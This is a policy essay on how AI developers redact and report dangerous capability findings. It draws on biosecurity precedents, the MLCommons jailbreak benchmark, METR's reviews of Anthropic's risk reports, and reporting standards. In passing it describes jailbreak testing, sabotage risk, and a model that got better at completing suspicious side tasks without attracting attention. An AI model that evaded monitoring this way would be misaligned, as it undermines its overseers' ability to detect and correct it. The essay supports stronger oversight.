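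Berns's and Kawaoka's explanations are compatible. A secure channel would have let the board give the details to health officials while keeping them from people who might misuse them. Without one, redaction would have kept them from health officials too, so it became harder to defend as the mutations looked more useful for surveillance. Both papers eventually appeared in full. An AI rule should set up its channel before anyone needs it, because the US government couldn't set one up in the roughly three months it had.

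NSABB later listed four features that might justify restricting a paper on H5N1: the potential harm is substantial, it could happen soon, countermeasures are inadequate, and someone misusing the paper would need little further information or expertise. A paper need not have all four, and one very severe risk could outweigh the rest. These are good tests for an AI developer's borderline cases, although the last is harder to apply when the model itself can supply some of the missing expertise.

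### The botulinum sequence

In October 2013 a team at the California Department of Public Health, led by Stephen Arnon, reported the first new type of botulinum toxin in more than 40 years. Botulinum toxin is the most poisonous substance known, and the team reported that existing antitoxins did not work against the new type. The team withheld the genetic sequence so that nobody could make the toxin before an effective antitoxin existed.

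The department told the media that federal agencies had wanted the sequence withheld, and later admitted that they had not. According to NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin* (2014), federal officials wanted the bacterial strain to test the national stockpile of antitoxins against it. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention first asked for the strain in 2011 and received it in January 2014. Other laboratories asked for the sequence and didn't get it. Andreas Rummel, a German toxin researcher, said that even part of the sequence would have improved the tests that doctors use to identify patients.

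Much of the alarm proved unfounded once the CDC had the strain. CIDRAP News reported in June 2015 that the CDC and the University of Wisconsin had found the toxin to be a hybrid of two known types, and that a licensed antitoxin already in the stockpile blocked it in mice and cell cultures. Susan Maslanka of the CDC guessed that the California team had used an older, less potent antitoxin. *Novel Botulinum Neurotoxins* gives some support to the original concern, reporting that existing antitoxins neutralise this toxin much less efficiently than they do the standard types.

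The sequence stayed secret for about 14 months. Scientists at the Food and Drug Administration, working with Rummel, determined it again from the strain. They published it in December 2014 in Gonzalez-Escalona, Thirunavukkarasu and colleagues' *Draft Genome Sequence of Bivalent Clostridium botulinum Strain IBCA10-7060*, already knowing of the CDC's encouraging early results. Arnon's team published its own complete version in 2021 and still called the toxin a new type.

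Paul Keim, a former chair of NSABB, thought the journal was right to publish the warning without the sequence, but that other researchers should have received the sequence in confidence, and sooner. He suggested that a neutral third party could handle such data, or that a sunset clause could force its eventual release. Either would suit an AI finding. If a developer shares its method with no one, a false alarm may go uncorrected for years. The people best placed to correct it are often rivals, and the developer has other reasons not to share the method with them.

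### The MLCommons rules

MLCommons, a consortium that develops shared AI benchmarks, had to make similar decisions in October 2026 about a test of how well models resist jailbreaks. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel et al., 2026) tested eight open-weight models on 24 harmful requests in each of 11 categories, first stated plainly and then disguised with known jailbreaks. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65% overall, and from 3.65% to 17.85% for indiscriminate weapons.

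Maple and colleagues treated every decision to publish as irreversible, because nobody can take back a published result. They judged each item by its worst realistic harm instead of its typical harm. For each category, they considered how severe, widespread and reversible the harm could be, whether the content had any lawful use, how sophisticated the likely attackers were, and whether those attackers lacked information or physical materials. The last question is especially useful because a technical detail adds less danger when the main obstacle is getting a rare material than when it is knowing what to do.

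The published results are mostly pooled. They show each model's overall grade and how the eight models did on average in each category of harm and against each broad type of jailbreak, but not which model gave the most help with weapons. Maple and colleagues also withheld the attack prompts, the code and the identity of the specific jailbreaks, but kept the full records for authorised auditors and researchers. Withholding this material protects the test as well as the public, since a developer could train its model on published prompts and improve its score without making the model safer.

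Results for a single model in a single category will stay private until MLCommons can give margins of error. Some of the uncertainty comes from the small number of requests. The 3.65% unsafe rate for weapons represents seven unsafe responses out of 192, an average of fewer than one per model. If one model gave a single unsafe response to its 24 plain requests, its measured rate would be about 4%, but its true rate could plausibly be from near zero to about 21%.

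Errors by the automated judge are a bigger problem. When Maple and colleagues compared it with human reviewers, it passed 16.4% of the unsafe responses as safe and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones as unsafe. At those rates, it would have flagged about 37.9% of the benchmark's responses even if all of them had been safe, but it flagged only 18.65%. Its accuracy evidently varies with the material, so subtracting a fixed error from each model's score would not correct the results.

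Maple and colleagues expect to publish only pooled results for weapons. For child sexual exploitation, they plan to name individual models once they have error margins, because child-safety experts told them that organisations fighting it would find the results valuable. Both categories received the same close scrutiny, but only in the second could defenders explain how they would use the extra detail.

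Pooling is a limited safeguard. The jailbreaks came from published papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions, and anyone can download the models, so a competent attacker could run a similar test. Pooling mainly denies less skilled people a shortcut, and it also deprives hospitals and schools of a useful comparison when they choose between the models.

The rule on error margins suits public rankings better than first warnings. A developer that has just seen an alarming result may have no margin to give, but the overseer still needs to hear about the result. When the public notice is due, the developer can give a range or say that it can't yet rule out a higher level, as OpenAI did with Astra.

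### Current practice in hacking and biology

Many AI benchmarks are much more open than this. Maple and colleagues note that the most widely used jailbreak benchmarks publish their prompts and automated judges, and that one, JailbreakBench, requires people who submit attacks to do the same.

Developers' reports on hacking tend to fall in between. OpenAI first published Astra's domain and provisional severity, and later its scores and descriptions of several tests, but it sent the two new software flaws privately to the maintainers. It also published how often Astra refused disallowed requests in its jailbreak tests, a kind of figure that MLCommons withholds for named models. Publishing that figure was reasonable because Astra was a closed model with other layers of protection that OpenAI could still improve, which nobody can do for every copy of an open-weight model. With Claude Mythos Preview,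 Anthropic published running totals of the flaws and kept the unrepaired ones private.

A redaction about a software flaw can end when users have installed the patch, but biology has no equivalent date. Developers' system cards commonly give biology results as total scores, or as the difference between people with and without the model, and leave out the questions and answers. That is about the right level of detail, but such a redaction could last forever by default. The developer should schedule a review, perhaps once a year, to check whether countermeasures have improved or the information has become public elsewhere.

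Biologists are still working out their own rules. Only a minority of life-science journals have written policies on research that could be misused, according to *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research*, and in the best-known disputes the editors and advisers eventually chose to publish. In August 2026, *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* recommended agreed criteria for redacting methods. It also recommended secure platforms, much like the channel NSABB needed in 2012, that give genuine researchers access and record who has looked at what.

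### Alarm without detail

A critic could argue that a report with the method cut out frightens readers, who can't check it, and still shows misusers where to look. The botulinum case supports the complaint about alarm. Smithsonian Magazine's *There's a New Breed of Botulism* told readers that there was no effective treatment, and outside scientists lacked the material they needed to show otherwise.

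Historical evidence also supports the complaint about advertising, since Japan and al-Qaeda both became interested in biological weapons without needing instructions for making them. Lewis and colleagues describe how the public renunciation of biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol, the 1925 treaty against their use, suggested to Japan that Western powers thought such weapons were useful. Japan then developed and used them. American worries about bioterrorism likewise prompted al-Qaeda to start its own programme.

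A report can leave out the method and still be specific about everything else. Readers are less likely to panic at the news that a model "could help create a weapon" if they also learn that it helped novices with some planning tasks, that the result comes from one small study, and that nobody has yet tested whether the novices could do the laboratory work. None of these details helps someone who wants to misuse the model. An independent evaluator who has seen the method can also say publicly whether the stated severity is right. In the case of the botulinum toxin, no outsider could do this until other laboratories had the strain.

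This reply is less convincing on advertising, because any honest warning draws some attention to the danger. The effect is probably small when the domain is broad, since misusers already know that people worry about AI and biological weapons. It could be large when the finding concerns one unusual method that few people have considered and nobody can yet defend against. In that case the developer should name only the broad domain, avoid ranking the danger against others and use as much of the embargo as it needs to have some defences ready by the time the notice draws attention.

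## Checking that redactions are justified

Developers usually choose their own redactions, and they may gain from hiding bad news. The details most useful to a rival or an attacker are often the ones a critic would need to show that a model is more dangerous than its developer admits. An outsider who sees only the redacted text can't tell whether the developer removed a passage to protect sensitive details or to hide bad news.

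Individually reasonable redactions can also mislead when taken together. Suppose a developer runs ten tests, and five suggest that its model is dangerous. It removes four of the alarming results because each would reveal something about how it trains models, and it happens to remove none of the reassuring ones. Readers see one alarming result out of six instead of five out of ten. Someone who checked each redaction separately might approve all four.

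Safety and commercial reasons for redaction are hard to separate. A training method that makes models more capable is a trade secret, and its spread could make the whole industry more dangerous. California's SB 53 accepts either reason and doesn't require anyone outside the company to compare the developer's justification with the redacted text.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most instructive case so far is METR's assessment, published on 5 November 2026, of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's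 models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

Brinsa reports that Anthropic gave METR more access than METR expected, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR worked from records and interviews and didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself. It controlled its own methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the published version. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted information.

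Anthropic had the right to redact, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still state its highest-level conclusions freely. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

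Readers can check part of this because METR published its analysis of a composite benchmark score, which had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations, that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The first would mean the acceleration was smaller than it looked. Outsiders can't tell whether the redacted evidence would help choose between them.

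In place of the missing evidence, METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss. The topics it could not discuss included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (gains from better methods rather than more computing power) and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR described every redaction that was important to its conclusions, either in the table or in the text, but found some hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

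The table is close to a redaction log and much better than black bars. Readers can see that METR considered bottlenecks. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR had observed none that would stop progress from accelerating further. But readers can't judge how hard METR looked or whether it dismissed one too quickly. METR itself thought the public had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

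#### Anthropic's reason

Anthropic told METR that it had removed confidential material because the material could help other AI companies move faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees its safety policy, made a similar argument on X and accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic later gave MPs much the same reason for refusing them the full report.

This reason is both commercial and safety-related. If rivals learned how to go faster, Anthropic would lose part of its lead, and the public would have less time to prepare for more capable models. The argument seems strong for estimates of algorithmic progress, because a rival could learn from them which lines of research are most productive. It is weaker for forecasts. A competitor that knew the benchmark score Anthropic expects next spring might plan better, but it still wouldn't know how to reach that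 score.

The redactions don't seem to be simply an attempt to hide bad news, because Anthropic let METR publish a conclusion that many people found alarming, and White (2026) told MPs that the company broadly agreed with it. Two other episodes are less reassuring. When METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report for its companion review, it found that Anthropic had expressed more confidence in the public version that the acceleration had not reached a factor of two. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion on it. A log of redactions would not have included the cancelled check, because METR had written nothing for Anthropic to remove. The public knows about it only because METR disclosed it.

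### Earlier reviews

METR's earlier reviews of Anthropic involved far less redaction. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts of its report and asked it to comment publicly on the differences. The report covered sabotage risk, the danger that a model acting on its own would contribute to a catastrophe. METR considered what kind of material Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons were sound, whether the redactions balanced the company's interests fairly against the public's, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements with the report.

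The redactions were small, and Anthropic marked each one where it occurred. They covered technical details of how the company filtered data and trained models, how its models differed from one another, and the state of its internal research. METR agreed that all of this was open to misuse or commercially sensitive.

METR objected that Anthropic had removed the information it used to rule out a dramatic jump in capability between two of its models, which was an important step in the argument that the newer one was safe. At METR's suggestion, the final version included a statement that Anthropic had given METR an estimate of the increase in effective computing power, but not the number itself. A summary like this is a very small burden on a developer and lets readers see which step of the argument they are taking on trust.

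METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered Claude Opus 4.6, checked the labels on five redactions. Anthropic had attributed four to intellectual property and one to public safety. METR found that one of the four contained no intellectual property, although it was commercially sensitive, and that the fifth's label should have included "operational security". It also thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside. These findings did not change METR's conclusions much, but they show that an evaluator can catch a wrong label even when the redaction itself is defensible.

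OpenAI's redactions to METR's evaluation of GPT-5 were also minor. Lucas Sato of METR listed them in reply to a question on an internet forum: details of a checklist of assurances from the company, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. He added that none had affected METR's conclusions. His short reply is a good redaction log, but it would have been more useful inside the report.

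#### Reports with no redactions

A report without redactions can still leave out a lot. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found no marked redactions in the relevant part of Anthropic's February risk report. But that part relied substantially on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that Anthropic had only summarised. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave out the underlying evidence.

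The Opus 4.6 review gives a more specific example. Anthropic had reported that the model was much better than its predecessors at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. It then told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model's true performance was probably lower. METR became slightly less worried about this ability and slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected errors. The report had never mentioned the problems, so Anthropic had nothing to redact. A rule should therefore require the log to list both the text that the developer removed and any important evidence that it left out.

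The most recent review without redactions is *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October. Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or vetoed it, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions in response to its feedback. But they worked only from the company's internal risk report, so they had fewer secrets to reveal than the team that studied the acceleration. Even an unused veto may have some effect, since reviewers who know that a company can block publication have a reason to be tactful.

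METR's access and Anthropic's redactions both grew between 2025 and November 2026. The two are probably connected, because an evaluator who sees live research data will want to write about more sensitive things. Developers might show evaluators less if a rule punished them for the number of redactions, so the rule should focus on whether each redaction is justified and what readers lose from it.

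### Trusting evaluators or publishing the evidence

Anthropic argues that evaluators with deep access can make up for much of what it can't publish. On 15 October 2026, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. The company wants to be publicly accountable, but says that some of the relevant information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see that information and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. Anthropic also says that evaluators need expertise and should not hold shares in the company they evaluate.

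METR's six-member team has nearly the same access to tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic also gave up any veto over publication of the team's risk analysis. This is a real improvement on the terms of the 20 October review, but a company that can't block a report may still be able to redact most of the evidence in it.

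Some evidence is hard for even a well-intentioned company to publish. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Claude Mythos, quotes Anthropic's explanation that human researchers had produced the model's identifiable gains without significant help from AI. The company based this on interviews with the people involved, which it called its most direct evidence and "the piece we are least able to substantiate publicly". Describing the advances in enough detail to prove this explanation could teach rivals how to repeat them. An evaluator inside the company could question the same people and tell the public whether the explanation held up.

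In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues for publishing as much of the evidence as possible. Cotra works at METR but was giving a personal view, six weeks before the acceleration report came out. Cotra starts from the premise that the science of measuring AI risk is immature. An accountant can certify a company's accounts because the rules for preparing them are settled, but no such rules exist for measuring whether people might lose control of an AI system. Companies' safety claims are often too vague to verify, so Cotra thinks the main task for outside investigators is to produce evidence that other scientists can interpret.

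Cotra expects three benefits. Developers could learn in detail what their competitors do about safety and test it on their own systems. Legal and social obstacles make this hard to do through private channels. Scientists outside the companies, who have less to gain from moving fast, could help set standards. Readers could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to hire a friendly one.

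Cotra accepts that some redactions are unavoidable. METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in described its methods in an appendix but left out its prompts and code. Cotra still thought a careful reader could interpret the findings roughly as well as its authors could.

The acceleration assessment strengthens Cotra's argument. METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its staff and Anthropic's researchers were both unsure how to combine it. Brinsa reports that METR's team was not unanimous about the main conclusion. A second opinion is valuable when people who have seen all the evidence disagree, but redaction prevents almost everyone else from giving one.

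#### Evaluators who need to be invited back

An evaluator also has reasons to avoid a fight over redactions. METR was unusually frank about this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies had no right to approve the final report, but each could redact or anonymise its own non-public information. Until a company approved some of its information for inclusion, it could also leave the study without the public finding out.

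METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgment it admitted was subjective. The companies removed some interesting supporting details without any note in the text. METR also set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions because it needed good relations with the companies, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It still stood by its conclusions.

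METR faced similar pressures in the acceleration assessment. It noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. One member of the team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. Charnock and colleagues suggest cooling-off periods in evaluators' contracts to protect developers' secrets. These periods could also stop a developer from offering jobs to the people assessing it.

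These admissions make METR more credible, but they also show why a rule shouldn't depend entirely on an evaluator's willingness to complain. Either the law has to guarantee the evaluator access, or somebody else has to see the unredacted text.

### What companies have hidden from investors

Securities law provides a longer record of companies redacting their own documents. US public companies must file their important contracts with the SEC, but they may black out sensitive terms such as prices. Until April 2019, a company had to ask the SEC for permission and show it the redacted text. Since then, companies have been able to redact most of these contracts without asking first. They must mark each gap, and they may remove only information that is immaterial to investors and of a kind they treat as confidential. SEC staff can still ask for the full text later.

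Some companies seem to have used redactions to hide bad news even when they needed permission to redact. In *Do Firms Redact Information from Material Contracts to Conceal Bad News?*, Bao, Kim and Su (2022) compared companies' requests for confidential treatment with unexplained short selling of their shares. Short sellers bet that a share price will fall, so unusual amounts of short selling may indicate bad news that managers know but haven't published. Companies with more unexplained short selling made more of these requests, and the link was stronger when executives had more to gain from a high share price and when outside monitoring was weak. Companies that redacted and had high unexplained short selling also performed worse later, and their shares were more likely to crash.

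Short selling is only an indirect sign of what managers knew, so the study can't show that any particular redaction hid bad news. Companies also often redact to keep information from competitors. *Redacting Proprietary Information at the Initial Public Offering* (Boone, Floros and Johnson, 2016) found that nearly 40% of companies going public redacted something, and that these companies tended to look like businesses with secrets worth protecting.

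Both studies concern the system in which companies had to ask before redacting, so they can't measure the effect of the 2019 change. But Bao, Kim and Su's results give some reason to worry about it. If managers tried to hide bad news from investors even when an official was going to read the redacted text, they have more opportunity now that an official probably won't.

Unlike Anthropic's agreement with METR, the SEC's rule bars companies from redacting information that is material to investors. If an AI rule did the same for information material to a report's readers, a developer could not have removed the evidence that most informed METR's conclusions. Banning such redactions would go too far, since some of that evidence might help rivals or attackers, but a redaction should get more checking when a conclusion depends more heavily on the redacted passage.

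### Comparing the checks

No single check covers every way of hiding a finding.

| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss | Precedent or proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redaction log | Unmarked gaps and vague reasons | Evidence that the developer never wrote down | METR's table of evidence it could and could not discuss |
| Unredacted copy for the overseer | False reasons, if somebody reads the copy | Problems that an understaffed office overlooks | EU model reports; the July FRONTIER text |
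| Evaluator's statement on whether conclusions depend on removed material | A reassuring report without its alarming evidence | Anything the evaluator did not see or chose not to contest | METR's reviews |
| Ban on removing findings because they are unfavourable | Open suppression | Suppression with a better excuse | Charnock and colleagues |
| Expiry date | Secrecy that outlasts its reason | Harm before the date arrives | SEC permissions before 2019, which lasted for a fixed period |
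| Appeal | A bad decision that someone has noticed | Decisions that nobody contests | Charnock and colleagues' escalation of unresolved concerns |

The log is the check that takes the least effort, and it makes the others easier. Each entry should give the location and rough length of the gap, the kind of information removed, one main reason for removing it, whether a conclusion depends on it, and whether it would make the danger look greater or smaller. An entry might read: "Two paragraphs of forecasts for the next model; commercial; supports the conclusion on pace; points to faster progress; review in June 2027." If even that would reveal too much, the developer could put the full entry in the overseer's copy and publish only its category.

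Recording whether the redacted evidence made the danger look greater or smaller would expose the trick with the ten tests. Readers would see that all four redactions removed evidence that made the danger look greater, and could ask why. Requiring one main reason for each redaction also helps, because the reason determines who may see the material. A commercial secret, for example, can still be shown to an overseer.

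The overseer should receive the log and the unredacted text together and test some of the entries. If five of the 40 redactions in a long report are improper, an official who checks eight at random has about a 69% chance of finding at least one of them. That is a decent deterrent for a few hours' work, especially if one bad redaction leads to a check of all the rest. When a report has only five redactions, as the Opus 4.6 report does, the official can read them all.

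Without such a duty, the government has to demand documents case by case. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Mowshowitz endorses the idea and would have Congress ask for METR's full report and whatever else the company knows. A subpoena might work once, but it is slow and depends on politicians knowing what to ask for.

#### Evaluators and findings

Charnock and colleagues propose terms that would strengthen the evaluator's position. The developer would see the report before publication and have a narrowly defined right to redact sensitive information. The evaluator would keep editorial control, so the developer could not remove a finding simply because it was unfavourable. The evaluator would also state whether any redactions were material to the conclusions, and would publish a detailed report at least every quarter. If the developer refused a request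 for information, it would have to give the evaluator a specific reason.

A ban on removing unfavourable findings is hard to enforce by itself because a developer can nearly always give another reason for a redaction. It would work better with a short list of things that nobody may redact from the evaluator's report. The list would include the evaluator's conclusions, its confidence in them, any disagreement with the developer and any check that the developer refused or cancelled. If stating the exact severity would help an attacker, the evaluator could give a range. Anthropic already allowed METR to publish most of these things in November, so the list wouldn't be a great burden.

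An evaluator's statement covers only what the evaluator saw. Charnock and colleagues point out that METR and Redwood Research could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data when they investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Evaluators should list such limits next to their statement on redactions, because "nothing important was removed" means much less if the developer never showed them the important evidence.

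#### Expiry and appeal

Commercial redactions should expire after a year unless the overseer agrees to extend them. AI methods quickly become outdated, and a forecast about a particular model is much less useful to rivals once that model is on sale. By then the forecast is more useful to everyone else, who can compare it with what happened to judge whether to trust the developer's forecasts. Redactions to prevent misuse should get the annual review already suggested for biology but not expire automatically, since a dangerous method may stay dangerous for decades.

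An evaluator that objects to a redaction needs a way to appeal. Charnock and colleagues would make a senior employee responsible for reviewing findings, and send serious or unresolved concerns to the board or another oversight body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Particularly serious concerns would go to a government body if other mechanisms had failed. This process is too slow for redactions, and every stage before the last leaves the decision with people who owe duties to the company. It makes sense for most other safety problems, because the company has to fix them.

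An evaluator should be able to appeal directly to the overseer, which could decide within ten working days. The disputed passage should stay hidden until then, but the rest of the report should come out on time with a note that the evaluator has objected. The overseer should also hear objections from outside researchers who have read the log. They can't know what the passage contains, but they may know that other companies publish the same kind of information without trouble.

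These checks will matter more if governments start to regulate the pace of AI development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has committed the company to embedded evaluators. According to White's letter to MPs, in early December he also proposed a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build better AI. Enforcing that limit would require measuring how fast AI is improving. The intermediate measures and estimates of algorithmic progress that Anthropic removed from METR's report are probably among the best evidence of this, and a regulator could hardly do without them.

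## What the report should contain

Even an unredacted report is of little use if it leaves out what the overseer needs to know. A company could truthfully report that its new model has "significantly improved cyber capabilities" and that "appropriate safeguards are in place". The overseer still couldn't tell whether anyone was already using the model, how hard the testers had tried, or whether anyone had to act that day.

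Ten fields would cover most of what an overseer needs. The developer must send a first notice within three days, interim reports every two weeks, and a final report once it has settled the main questions.

| Field | Why the overseer needs it | First notice | Interim report | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model version and where it is in use | To know who can reach the danger now | Required | Any changes | Every version affected |
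| Claim | To know which threshold is at stake, and for what kind of user | Required, as "may meet" or "meets" | Any revision | Conclusion, with the evidence that would have changed it |
| Results with and without safeguards | To compare today's danger with the danger if the safeguards fail | Whatever exists | Both | Both, with attempts to defeat the safeguards |
| Elicitation effort | To judge whether the true capability is higher | Hours and tools | Further attempts | Full method, in a confidential annex |
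| Baseline | To see what the model itself adds | Previous model, if tested | Progress on a human comparison | Best comparison available |
| Uncertainty | To decide how firmly to act | Main doubts | Margins of error | Margins and any disagreements |
| Who tested | To judge independence and expertise | Teams involved | Any outside testers | Outside testers' own statement |
| Decision taken | To see whether to intervene | Required | Any changes | Final decision and who made it |
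| What was withheld | To know what to ask for | Kind of material | Redaction log | Complete log |
| Date of next update | To notice silence | Required | Required | Review date, or "closed" |

A developer that has something to report already knows the four required items. For the other six, it should be allowed to answer "not yet known" in the first notice if it gives a date by which it expects to know. It should not leave a field blank, because the overseer couldn't tell whether the developer had missed the question or was avoiding it.

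The report should give the exact version of the model, because versions are easy to confuse. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, point out that one model may appear in different sources as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4". Without the exact version, an overseer can't check whether the company tested the model it is about to release. The report should also cover use by the developer's own staff, who may be running a version without the safeguards that customers get.

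The entry on withheld material can be short. METR's study of AI agents inside four companies opens with the dates of the assessment and one sentence stating that, except where noted, no company had redacted anything important to the study's conclusions.

### Results with and without safeguards

An overseer needs results from tests run both with and without safeguards. Tests without safeguards show what someone could do with a stolen copy of the model or after finding a good jailbreak, while tests with them show what an ordinary user can do today. Developers have often published only one of the two.

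*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) reviewed six developers' safety reporting for FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation. Only OpenAI gave detailed results from tests both with and without safeguards, for its o1 model. Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 but did not define how often these still refused, and it did not report results with safeguards. Google reported results for Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards. Meta wrote one sentence about weapons risks from Llama 3.1 and didn't make clear which version it had tested. Alibaba published a cursory check of one model's safeguards. DeepSeek reported no safety tests for V3, and *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) adds that it reported none for R1.

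Bowen and colleagues ran a small experiment on four models to show why the pairing matters. They measured knowledge with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that were harmless enough for the models to answer. They then had a model rewrite the questions as open-ended requests, kept the 39 that an automated filter classified as unsafe, and counted how often each model complied.

| Model | Correct answers | Complied with unsafe requests |
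|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

Readers need both columns, because the first alone doesn't separate GPT-4o from o1, and the second alone doesn't separate o1 from Gemini. If 60% correct is the danger threshold, GPT-4o needs better safeguards before any release. For o1, the priority is to stop people from stealing the weights or training the safeguards away. The other two might be safe even with their weights released.

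These conclusions are only illustrations. The 60% line was arbitrary, and at 80% none of the four models would count as dangerous. With 39 requests, the difference between 10% and 15% is about two answers. The models are long out of date, and FAR.AI had no access to versions without safeguards, so it estimated their knowledge from the public versions.

The report should include test results for the model both with and without its safeguards. A model that can't do harm doesn't need to refuse, so evidence that it can't may justify releasing it. But that evidence doesn't show whether the same safeguards will hold on the next, more capable model. A version without safeguards may not exist, and creating one gives thieves something more dangerous to steal. For a finding near a threshold for severe harm, the developer should accept that risk and keep the version under tight security. If the developer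 has only one set of results when the first notice is due, it should state which set is missing.

### Anthropic's survey of 16 staff

A report can contain a claim, a test and a result even when the test and result don't support the claim. In May, for example, METR (2026) judged that the staff survey behind Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence for the report's conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low.

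The key question in the survey was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. METR found that the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". All 16 people could have chosen it while believing the chance was 40%, which is not very low.

Five participants initially gave survey answers that implied more risk than those of the other 11. Anthropic contacted only those five, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five never directly answered the question. METR saw only summaries of these conversations. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed people hard, but it thought that staff might feel more pressure in a conversation than in a survey. The survey's wording may also have influenced their answers, since the key table concerned capabilities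 "that we don't expect to see".

The argument also had a gap. Anthropic treated the lack of full automation as enough to make the risk low, but AI could dramatically speed up research while people still chose its direction. By November, Anthropic was telling investors about this kind of acceleration.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use in which nobody had credibly reported the model automating a field of research. If it had seen only Anthropic's evidence, it would probably have disagreed. An overseer reading a first notice about an unreleased model would have no evidence from public use.

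METR found the evidence in Anthropic's sabotage report on the same model generally clear, so the problem wasn't general to the company's reporting. A form could have prevented the miscount by requiring raw numbers (11 of 16 at first, 15 after follow-up, one unanswered). It couldn't have fixed the "<50%" option, which Anthropic needed to notice before sending out the survey. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1%", asking more people and using neutral wording.

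Findings about automated research also need evidence other than opinion. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures, including how researchers spend their time, how often companies use AI for high-stakes decisions, and incidents in which AI systems subvert their instructions or controls. It suggests that governments collect some of this data confidentially, perhaps as industry-wide totals. Totals would protect trade secrets, but an overseer couldn't use them to judge one company's finding.

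### The STREAM standard

The most detailed template for reporting dangerous capability tests is STREAM, which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, developed with advice from 23 experts in government, industry and research. It covers benchmarks on chemical and biological weapons, but not uplift studies or red-teaming. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups:

- the threat that the test is relevant to
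- how people built and graded the test
- elicitation
- the model's performance
- the baseline
- how the developer interpreted the results

A developer earns one point for each criterion it satisfies, half a point if it meets only a stated minimum, and otherwise nothing. For example, it gets half a point for publishing one sample question and answer, and the full point if it also states whether the sample is typical. It may black out the dangerous parts. If it has to withhold something altogether, it can still get credit by showing the material to an independent body and including that body's statement. This is similar to the approach to redactions suggested above.

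Everything must be in one document, so readers don't have to search for a baseline in another paper. But STREAM measures only how well a developer reports its tests. A company could score full marks for clearly reporting a very poor test, although readers would at least be able to see its flaws.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two of the three researchers scored most tests independently, all three settled disagreements together, and they sent the results to the companies for comment. A report could meet at most 23 of the 28 criteria, because some are alternatives. At least one developer fully met each of eight criteria, and at least one partly met each of another eight. No developer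 met the remaining seven, which included giving a sample question, describing elicitation in full and stating what evidence would have changed the conclusion.

Individual tests scored lower than this combined total. Anthropic at least partly met 11 of 23 criteria for its best-reported test, and Google 5 of 19. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 on one test and 8 of 22 on another.

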